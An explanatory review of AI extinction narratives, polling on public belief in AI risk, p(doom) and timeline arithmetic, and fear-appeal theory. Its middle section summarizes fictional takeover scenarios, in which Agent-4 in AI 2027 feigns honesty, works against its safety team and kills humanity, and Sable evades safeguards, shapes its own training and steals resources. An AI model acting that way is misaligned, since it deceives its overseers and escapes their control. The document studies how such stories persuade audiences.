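# Doom narratives about AI: how their timing and framing affect what the public believes

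## Doom narratives, timelines and public belief: the terms needed

A doom narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a story or message in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Such narratives reach the public through books, films, open letters, scenarios that put a date on each step, and resignation statements from AI company employees. Pollsters, political scientists and campaign groups have studied how these narratives affect audiences. Their results are hard to compare, partly because "belief in AI risk" has no settled meaning and partly because only some kinds of study can establish cause and effect.

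An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Extinction is the clearest case, but a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs also counts. Writers usually contrast existential risk with immediate harms, the damage AI does now or will do soon, such as job loss, biased decisions, misinformation and harm to children. Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws concern away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this claim the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

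The term p(doom), written in the notation of probability theory, refers to a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It began as shorthand among programmers and AI researchers and spread to newspapers in 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization that polls Americans about AI, cited estimates by well-known researchers and writers ranging from 2% to over 90%. The estimates vary partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. People differ on whether to count loss of control as well as extinction, and on whether to assume that governments will step in. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, took a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers and added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They acknowledge that the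 instruction may have raised the answers.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI capability, or the catastrophe said to follow from it, will arrive. These two dates can be far apart. For example, someone may expect AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 but expect any disaster to come decades later. A timeline also doesn't imply a particular p(doom), because a person can think that powerful AI is very near and that it will almost certainly turn out well.

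Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue a message stresses. Pollsters also frame issues, whether or not they intend to. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of US adults expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made respondents think of hostile machines. But it also offered more finely graded answers, so the two polls can't show how much of the gap the phrase explains.

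### The 2023 extinction statement

This research refers repeatedly to the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred scientists and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed when it was published.

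The organizers said that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion and show worried experts how many others shared their view. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they added that the harms people already suffer from AI need attention too.

The sentence contains no date, probability, policy or explanation of how extinction would happen, which made it easy to sign and to reuse in surveys. Within days, Rethink Priorities put it to 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. Kestin and Soares also cite a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, in which 70% agreed, and a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% did. These surveys used the same wording but different populations and methods, so the spread from 40% to 70% does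 not measure a change in opinion over time.

It is also unclear what respondents mean when they agree with the CAIS statement, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably want the world to work on preventing it, given the stakes. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample for their reasons. Many of those who disagreed said that other problems were more pressing, or that AI was not a threat yet but might become one. Only 8.8% said that AI would remain under human control. Much of the disagreement was therefore about priorities and timing, and did not rule out that AI could become dangerous.

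### Five meanings of belief

At least five different attitudes go by the name of believing in AI risk.

1. Judging an AI catastrophe possible.
2. Giving it a probability.
3. Worrying about it.
4. Ranking it among the important problems. Researchers call this salience.
5. Supporting a measure against it, or doing something oneself, such as signing a petition or changing one's vote.

Most Americans think extinction from AI is possible. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 13% would put the chance of it happening by 2100 at exactly zero. The probabilities people gave were skewed, with an average of 26%, a median of 15% and a most common answer of about 1%, so a newspaper could truthfully report any of the three as the public's view.

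In the same poll, 68% said they worried at most a little in their daily life about the negative effects of AI. The question covered every kind of negative effect, so worry about extinction in particular was presumably even lower. General worry about AI's effects has since grown, but Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 56% of adults still worry only a little or not at all.

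Far more people supported action on AI than worried about it. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some AI research and that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In the same sample, only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. Supporting a measure in a poll commits respondents to nothing, and few studies observe what they go on to do.

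The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, shows most clearly how one person can score high on one meaning and low on another. In the poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Of all respondents, 25% said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

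By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI near the top. About one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. With numbers this small, rounding could change either figure considerably, but expecting extinction seems to have had little connection with treating AI as a leading issue. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, an American magazine, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. That is plausible, but the poll did not test it.

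Some survey questions mix the meanings together. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities objected that "concerned" could mean how probable respondents thought the outcome was, how bad they thought it would be, or how anxious they felt. The same problem affects Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely respondents thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given harm. They then realized that the question combined likelihood and severity, so in their later studies they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it occurred.

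### Why a probability needs a time limit

The claim "There is a 10% chance that AI will wipe us out" is incomplete without a time period. A 10% chance over ten years would be an emergency, but spread over a thousand years it would be a smaller danger than many that people already live with. Pollsters often leave the period out. For example, the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* comes from a Politico survey in which respondents said that AI could destroy humanity "one day".

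Leaving out the time limit can change the result. In a 2023 poll, YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. In April of that year, Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. The two pollsters used different answer scales, which may explain part of the gap between 44% and 22%, but not the rise from 9% to 22%, because those two figures come from the same sample and scale.

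A common yardstick for probabilities over different periods is the yearly rate. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened so far, and suppose it never changes. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through ten is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself ten times. If the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10%, the chance of getting through is 90%, so

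(1 − *r*)^10 = 0.9

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low, because each later year's risk applies only if humanity has got that far.

Spread over fifty years, the same 10% comes to about 0.21% a year, and over a century to about 0.105%. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore have in mind annual risks that differ by a factor of ten. Someone who says "10% in ten years" and someone who says "41% in fifty" can also hold the same view, because a steady risk of 1.05% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and 41% over fifty. The median answer in the June 2023 poll, 15% by 2100, works out at about 0.21% a year, a fifth of the rate implied by 10% within ten years. This conversion applies only to probabilities. The 9% and 22% in the April poll are shares of people, so neither can be calculated from the other.

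A constant yearly risk is a convenient assumption, but few AI forecasters believe it. Someone who expects dangerous systems around 2035 will put the yearly risk near zero before then and much higher afterwards. Moving the date in a doom narrative therefore changes which years the audience is told to fear, as well as the period over which a fixed total risk is spread.

### What each kind of study can show

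A poll records what a sample of people answer at one moment. With a good sample, or careful weighting of a skewed one, it describes a population, but it cannot show why people think as they do. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good also tended to worry about it, and that this link was stronger than the link between worry and expecting extinction. Expecting harm may cause worry, worry may lead people to expect harm, or a gloomy temperament may cause both.

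Repeating a poll can show that opinion changed, but it can't establish why. The extinction statement appeared between Rethink Priorities' polls of April and June 2023, and the share of adults who worried little or not at all fell from 72% to 68%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April one, where 50% would mean no difference. Even a large increase in worry would not have proved that the statement caused it, because there was plenty of other news about AI in those weeks.

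In a before-and-after study, the same people answer twice, with a message in between. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a one-hour Harvard event in March 2026, at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of catastrophe rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The event probably caused the change, since little else can have happened to these people within the hour, but it is harder to say what about the event caused it. There was no control group that sat through a different talk, and people who have just heard a speaker argue a case may feel pressure to agree, even when they answer anonymously. The audience had also chosen to come, and their median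 answer before the talk was already far above the 5% median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

In a randomized survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent to a message and then compare the groups' average answers. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the messages. Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI's existential risks, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read none.

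This design gives the best evidence about causes, but it has limits. It usually measures reactions minutes after a single exposure, among people paid to take surveys. It also tests each message as a whole. A headline about extinction differs from one about biased hiring in date, scale, strangeness and vividness, so if the two produce different answers, the experiment alone doesn't show which difference was responsible.

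A message test is a study, usually run for a campaign, of which messages an audience finds most convincing or motivating. For example, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which is concerned with mobilizing the public, argues that speaking directly about the most severe risks will not build the civil society movement its authors want. If the testers assign messages at random and measure opinions afterwards, the message test is a survey experiment. Some testers instead ask people to rate messages side by side, which shows which one they prefer. That is useful to a campaign, but people are poor judges of what would change their minds, and their favorite may be the message they already agreed with.

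We need evidence on two questions. The first is whether people respond differently to the same catastrophe when only the rpredicted year changes. The second is whether they respond differently to extinction than to lost jobs or harm to children when the danger is equally near. In both cases, the difference could be in any of the five meanings of belief.

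## How the main AI catastrophe stories are built and for whom

Outside experiments, doom narratives that differ in the year of the catastrophe or the kind of harm also differ in who is speaking, how fully the author explains the steps leading to disaster, and what the audience could do about it. Any of these differences might explain why one story persuades people and another doesn't.

Five texts from 2025 and 2026 show the range of these stories. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit of forecasters, gives the most precise dates. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers and gave no date. Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, compared the present to February 2020, just before the Covid-19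 pandemic reached most of his readers, in *Something big is happening in AI*, which *Fortune* shortened from his essay on X, "Something Big Is Happening". Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, describes how the director Daniel Roher wonders whether this is a good time to have a child in his documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, contrasts the way AI researchers talk with posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL", which protesters from the group Stop AI have carried.

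The harm in Shumer's essay, at least as *Fortune* printed it, is lost work, so it is not strictly a doom narrative. It belongs in the comparison because it spread further than the others and has a similar structure, in which an insider warns a public that hasn't noticed.

| Text | Source of the harm | Date | Probability | Messenger | Remedy | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI with hidden goals, and a US–China race | Superhuman AI in 2027, extinction in 2030 | The path its authors found most plausible | Forecasters, one formerly at OpenAI | A separate plan, published in 2026 | Specialists, then YouTube viewers |
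| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Any superintelligence built with methods like today's | None | Near certainty, if anyone builds it | Two longtime AI safety researchers | A treaty to halt development | Policymakers and general readers |
| Shumer's essay | AI that does office work | One to five years | Told as fact | Head of an AI company | Learn to use AI, save money | Friends and family outside technology |
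| *The AI Doc* | AI that no longer needs people | Within a childhood, for some | Interviewees disagree | A father-to-be | Public discussion | Cinema audiences, especially parents |
| Stop AI posters | AI | None | Certainty | Protesters | Stop AI | Passers-by |

### The route to disaster

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose executives use AI to speed up AI research. Each version of its system helps build the next, and by September 2027 some 300,000 copies of a version called Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended. The AI Futures Project attributes this to OpenBrain's training, which mainly rewarded success at hard tasks and rewarded honesty only where somebody could check, so Agent-4 learned to look honest.

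The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to shelve Agent-4 and risk losing the company's lead over a Chinese rival that is two months behind. They vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. It designs a successor that serves its own goals, and officials in Washington come to rely on the successor's advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace between the two countries that really serves the AIs. By mid-2030 people are in the way of a growing robot economy, and the AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In a second ending, the committee slows down and humans stay in control.

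Yudkowsky and Soares tell a faster story. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 AI chips for sixteen hours to test its mathematical ability. During the run, Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the company's safeguards, tested only on earlier models, fail to catch. It also influences its own further training, so that the version sold to consumers shares its aims. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes the rest. Copies of Sable steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and release an infection that feels like a light cold and causes cancer a month later. People desperate for cures give Sable more and more computing power, until it no longer needs human help.

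Alexander prefers the plot of *AI 2027*, which he praises as boring. He objects that Sable's main advantage, a technique that makes it much smarter the more chips it runs on, is an extra, unjustified assumption. He also thinks readers are more likely to find the whole story crazy with each new twist. Alexander is hardly neutral, because he rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style for its authors, and he is guessing about how readers react.

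The authors of both stories accept that detail makes a story less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website. Suppose a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is then

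0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Extinction could still be much more likely than that, because many other sequences might end in the same place.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on this distinction. They write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction", and in *Why did you pick this setup?* they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. So a reader who finds Sable far-fetched has not refuted them, and one who finds it gripping has gained no reason to think extinction likely.

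The other three texts describe far fewer of the steps that would lead to catastrophe. Shumer argues that because AI now does his technical work, it will soon do the work of lawyers, accountants and doctors. One of Roher's interviewees compares people to ants, which road builders kill in large numbers without any ill will. The Stop AI poster doesn't describe any steps.

### Dates and probabilities

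*AI 2027* puts the completion of superhuman AI in December 2027 and human extinction about two and a half years later, and the two dates are easy to confuse. The authors were also less sure of 2027 than the title suggests. Lifland told AXRP that when they started writing, the timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, meaning the date by which he gave even odds of artificial general intelligence. By the time of publication, 2027 was only the single most likely year, and the authors' medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable, as 2027 would be if it had a 15% chance and every other year had less. The AI Futures Project added a note about this to the top of the scenario in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, and the authors have since revised their dates.

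In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date, distinguishing "easy calls and hard calls". Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States in 1939 that nuclear weapons were coming but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. They cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters' estimate for the arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 in two years. Dangerous AI might take another decade or follow from a breakthrough tomorrow, they write, and humanity has to act without knowing which.

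If a catastrophe story gives no dates, its authors can't be embarrassed by a missed deadline, but readers in 2030 or 2035 will have no way to tell whether they were wrong. The AI Futures Project chose specific dates partly so that people could check years later who had been right.

The claim in the book is also conditional. If we ignore the ways in which weaker AI might kill everyone, then

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(extinction if someone builds it)

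where superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the second factor is close to 1 for anything built with methods like today's, and they want governments to push the first toward 0. A reader could accept their whole argument and still have a low p(doom), if that reader expected a worldwide ban. The authors themselves don't seem to expect one. Alexander finds them cagey about their own number but puts it at around 95–99%.

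Shumer conveys time mostly by analogy. In February 2020, people who stockpiled toilet paper looked foolish, but about three weeks later they no longer did. Shumer uses the comparison to suggest how near the change is and how today's doubters will look afterwards. But he picked a case in which the alarm was justified. Astral Codex Ten uses the early weeks of Covid in the same way, but also gives a counterexample. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilization of millions of people, and the predicted disaster never came.

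*The AI Doc* expresses the deadline for catastrophe as a stage of childhood. In the film, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, describes friends working on AI risk who think that "their kids won't see high school". Parents will judge how soon that is by their own children's ages, so it will seem ten years away to a viewer with a four-year-old and two years away to one with a twelve-year-old. Viewers without children may not think of a date at all.

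### Messengers and remedies

The people who tell these stories claim authority in different ways. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, and the scenario's preface lists predictions he got right in 2021. Yudkowsky and Soares have done decades of research, and their publisher added endorsements from outside the field. One came from Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, who doubts that AI will lead to extinction but thinks governments should take precautions. Shumer presents himself as close enough to see what is coming but too unimportant to influence it. Roher has no expertise, and his film starts with the questions a worried viewer might have.

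The remedies differ even more. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that even its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The public has little influence in the story. In October 2027, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, but the committee carries on regardless. By 2028, people joke about AI safety researchers because the disasters they kept predicting haven't happened. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same team published in 2026, does make a proposal. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview in which Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China might agree to slow down.

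Yudkowsky and Soares use the book to call for a treaty that bans further AI progress, inspectors who monitor large collections of AI chips, and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers in countries that defy the ban. They suggest that ordinary readers talk to people they know, protest and vote. Alexander thinks the authors spend too long on how a ban would work and too little on how to get governments to agree to one.

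Shumer advises readers to pay $20 a month for the best AI model, spend an hour a day experimenting with it, build up savings and stop steering their children toward careers that may vanish. These steps are easy for individuals to take, unlike negotiating a treaty, but they would help some readers stay ahead of others rather than prevent the harm he predicts.

### How many people they reached

About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Specialists took it up quickly, and within two weeks Kokotajlo and Lifland were discussing it with a law scholar on a podcast for a legal and national security audience (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, 2025). The much larger audience came through video. 80,000 Hours announced a film version in *The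 AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) and said it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. Its staff had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by December 2025, according to the organization's review of its first two videos, and had passed 10 million when the third was released in March 2026.

Many of those viewers did not see how the story ends. People watched 29% of the video on average, so at most about 29% of views reached the end. The average view lasted a little over nine minutes (1.4 million hours across 8.9 million views). Viewers who stayed only for the opening still heard that the scenario predicts human extinction.

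Shumer's figures are larger but less informative. Two days after he posted the essay, X showed 73 million views, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which calls the site's metrics "not-always-reliable". Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* cites a later report in *The Guardian* of more than 80 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and many of those people will have scrolled past.

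*The AI Doc* had a far smaller audience in cinemas. It took $646,020 from 786 American theaters on its opening weekend, or about $820 per theater, and around $1.27 million in all, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that total would be a little over 100,000 admissions, though these viewers paid and most presumably watched all 104 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares' book was a *New York Times* bestseller, according to its American publisher, but that doesn't tell us how many buyers read it.

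Audience figures show how many people a text reached, and a close reading shows what its writers tried to do, but neither shows how it affected anyone's beliefs. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching its *AI 2027* video and whether the video changes their behavior. The comments it received were mostly positive, though some viewers called the video speculative or alarmist, and commenters are unlikely to be typical viewers.

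### Retelling a story for a new audience

The video version of *AI 2027* keeps the plot but is partly an appeal to viewers. The original *AI 2027* says its scenario is not an exhortation. In the video, the presenter, Aric Floyd, says near the start that the story ends in extinction "unless we make different choices". He tells viewers that the jobs at risk probably include theirs, and he stops at the committee's vote to ask what they would do.

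AI in Context, the YouTube channel of 80,000 Hours, also retold the Sable story and published a list of its changes. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the team simplified the plot because it had forty minutes for both the story and the book's main arguments. The team also made Sable more like current AI, to show that a dangerous AI might not need any major breakthrough. In the book, Sable reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read and works as a single mind spread over many chips, while in the video it reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. These changes also happen to remove the assumption that Alexander found hardest to accept.

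Stories for policymakers present the same danger as a matter of national security. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and how a security official would report this to a head of state. Such a threat fits the work officials already do, and they can respond by preparing for it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) has extinction in its title but focuses on institutions. In one of its scenarios, countries build an "off switch", the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, which they could later use to halt development worldwide.

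Parents get a gentler version in *The AI Doc*. The distributor's synopsis on Rotten Tomatoes introduces a father-to-be trying to understand "all this AI insanity". Roher first meets people who expect extinction, then people who expect enormous benefits. Common Sense Media's guide for parents calls the film alarming but thoughtful. Tallerico complains that it gives too little time to harms AI can already cause, such as fake nude images of people.

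Protesters have only a few words to reach passers-by, most of whom are voters. The Stop AI poster turns a risk into a certainty and leaves out everything else. AI researchers instead state probabilities and give more detail. Wennerberg quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who during the wave of insider warnings in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Wennerberg also describes a long post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life for his readers, because they are dead or enslaved, or because of side effects such as major wars.

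Those two sentences make very different claims in equally dry language. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, so Shlegeris's figure is around nineteen times as high per year, though it also covers outcomes short of death. A reader could easily miss the difference among the qualifications.

Wennerberg thinks researchers' calm tone makes them hard to believe. If he thought there was a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, he writes, he would be out of his mind with fear and wouldn't be making charts. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates, and these protesters' sincerity is hard to doubt. His view is one blogger's impression, and a frantic researcher might well lose credibility in other ways. But it points to a problem for anyone who writes these messages, because the qualifications that make a claim accurate can also make the speaker seem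 not to believe it.

### Is extinction talk marketing?

Some critics suspect that these stories serve the AI industry. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the industry has imposed the idea of extinction on the public. In his view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and the supposed danger of AI adds to the myth, since only a work of genius could be so dangerous. He thinks it is a mistake to argue with insiders about probabilities, because doing so accepts their framing. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the power of AI products and plays down more ordinary harms. An interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* put a version of this suspicion to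 Amodei, telling him that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as "all marketing".

The usual reply is that many of the people giving the warnings have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which 80,000 Hours says meant giving up equity worth millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as promotion. These people may have other interests, such as book sales, donations to their organizations or a reputation for having been right, but those interests don't depend on AI companies doing well.

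The reply works against the charge of insincerity but less well against Ball, who thinks that people in the industry have come to believe their own myth. On his account, a researcher could resign in complete good faith and still add to the impression that AI is nearly all-powerful. But if the argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, those motives can't be used to show that the warnings are false, and a belief that suits a company can still be true. Warnings of extinction also work against AI companies' interests, since they give governments a reason to regulate them. Marx's further claim, that such talk draws attention away from ordinary harms, is a version of the distraction hypothesis, which experiments can test.

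The charge fits Shumer's essay best of the five texts, although the essay isn't about extinction. He runs an AI company, urges readers to buy AI subscriptions, and tells them to follow him on X to learn which model to choose. The critic Paulo Carvao, whom Wikipedia quotes, wrote that the essay "reads at times like a sales pitch". *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) accepts that AI can now do complex work very quickly but calls the essay's tone irresponsible.

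## What theories of risk communication predict

Doom narratives differ in how soon the catastrophe comes, how detailed they are and whether they include a remedy. Psychologists have theories about how each of these affects an audience, but they developed almost all of them without AI in mind. Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, on subjects such as smoking and breast cancer, and from students filling in questionnaires. Applying it to human extinction requires much extrapolation, and some of the best-known theories have done badly when other laboratories repeated the original experiments.

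### Distance and abstraction

Construal level theory, as Trope and Liberman (2010) describe it in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, concerns psychological distance, or how far an event feels from the self in the here and now. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely. According to the theory, people picture distant events abstractly, in terms of a few essential features, and near events concretely. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

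Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* predicts that abstract features will weigh more in people's responses to the distant future than to the near future. On this theory, people think of a catastrophe in 2100 as "the end of humanity", and of one in 2030 in terms of particular cities, hospitals and children. They also judge distant plans mainly by whether the goal is desirable and near ones more by whether they are feasible. Someone reading about 2100 may therefore ask whether humanity's survival is worth protecting, and nearly everyone will agree that it is. Someone reading about 2030 may ask how an AI would get hold of a biological weapon, or how governments could negotiate a treaty in time. The theory doesn't quite imply that a nearer date makes the danger more alarming, because it could make readers more skeptical as well as more engaged.

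In the classic experiment, published in 1998, Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, then choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description much more often. The difference was *d* = 0.92, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.92 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary). If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than a randomly chosen person from the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

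Calderon and colleagues organized 78 laboratories to repeat this experiment and run three similar ones, with 11,775 participants in total. In the time experiment, 2,941 participants chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, a *d* of 0.08, or about 52% on the same measure. A separate check confirmed that next year felt much further away than tomorrow, but this distance had very little effect on how abstractly participants thought.

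The test of likelihood bears on p(doom). Participants imagined helping a friend to move house if the friend got a new job, and the friend's chance of getting it was either 95% or 5%. The theory predicts more abstract thinking at 5%, but the difference was only 0.03 and could easily have been zero. Calderon and colleagues also cite a reanalysis of the earlier literature that corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. It put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero, although a 2015 meta-analysis of the same data had found a medium-sized effect. (A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically.)

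Dates may still matter in doom narratives. The experiment used one questionnaire, about activities such as locking doors, and didn't test whether distance changes people's decisions. Its one-year gap is also much smaller than the gap between 2030 and 2100. But the results remove the most common reason for expecting a nearer date to persuade people, which is that it makes the danger concrete. If a nearer date does persuade people, it may simply be because more of them expect to be alive then.

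### Threat and efficacy

Theories of fear appeals deal with personal danger directly. In the 1950s, psychologists thought of fear as a drive, like hunger, that pushes people to act until it subsides. They expected moderate fear to work best, because a terrified audience would stop listening. Later studies did not support this, and researchers began to study what people think about a threat as well as how they feel. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte combined the two approaches in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, which introduced the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail.

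In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and relevant, they become afraid, and the fear leads them to consider whether the proposed response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

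Frightened people who think they can deal with a danger try to control it, usually by following the advice. Those who think they can't try to control their fear instead. They may deny that they are at risk, avoid thinking about the subject, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied this model to environmental risks as well as health. Environmental risks are closer to AI because one person can rarely remove them alone.

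*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would rate high on severity, because the threat it describes is the death of everyone. Its proposed treaty offers response efficacy to readers who think a worldwide ban could work. Self-efficacy is harder to provide, because voting and protesting are many steps away from an international agreement. Shumer's advice provides more of it. The Stop AI posters give passers-by a threat and two words of instruction. According to the model, frightened people who can't see how to help should be the most likely to dismiss the whole idea as science fiction.

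This means that a person who dismisses a warning about AI may never have found it believable, or may have found it so believable that denial was the only comfortable response. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a shortened French translation of their earlier meta-analysis, recommend measuring defensive reactions for this reason. A campaign that had no effect should strengthen the threat, but one that made people defensive should strengthen the remedy, and more fear could make their reaction worse.

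#### What the meta-analyses found

Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) concluded that strong fear appeals persuade better than weak ones, and that strong fear with low efficacy produces the most defensive responses. Stronger fear appeals had a correlation of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behavior. These effects are small. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.14 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.28. The correlation with defensive reactions was larger, at 0.20. Because defensive people were also less likely to accept the advice, an average effect can hide a split in which some people move toward the speaker's view and others move away from it.

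The same data did not support the most distinctive part of Witte's model. The model treats threat and efficacy as multiplying each other:

persuasion = threat × efficacy

If efficacy is zero, making the threat more frightening gains nothing. A simpler model adds them:

persuasion = threat + efficacy

The additive model predicts that a frightening message helps even without a remedy, and that adding a remedy helps further. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, and when efficacy was low, high-threat messages were still more persuasive than low-threat ones. These results fit the additive model better, but they note that few studies were available for this test and that interactions are hard to detect.

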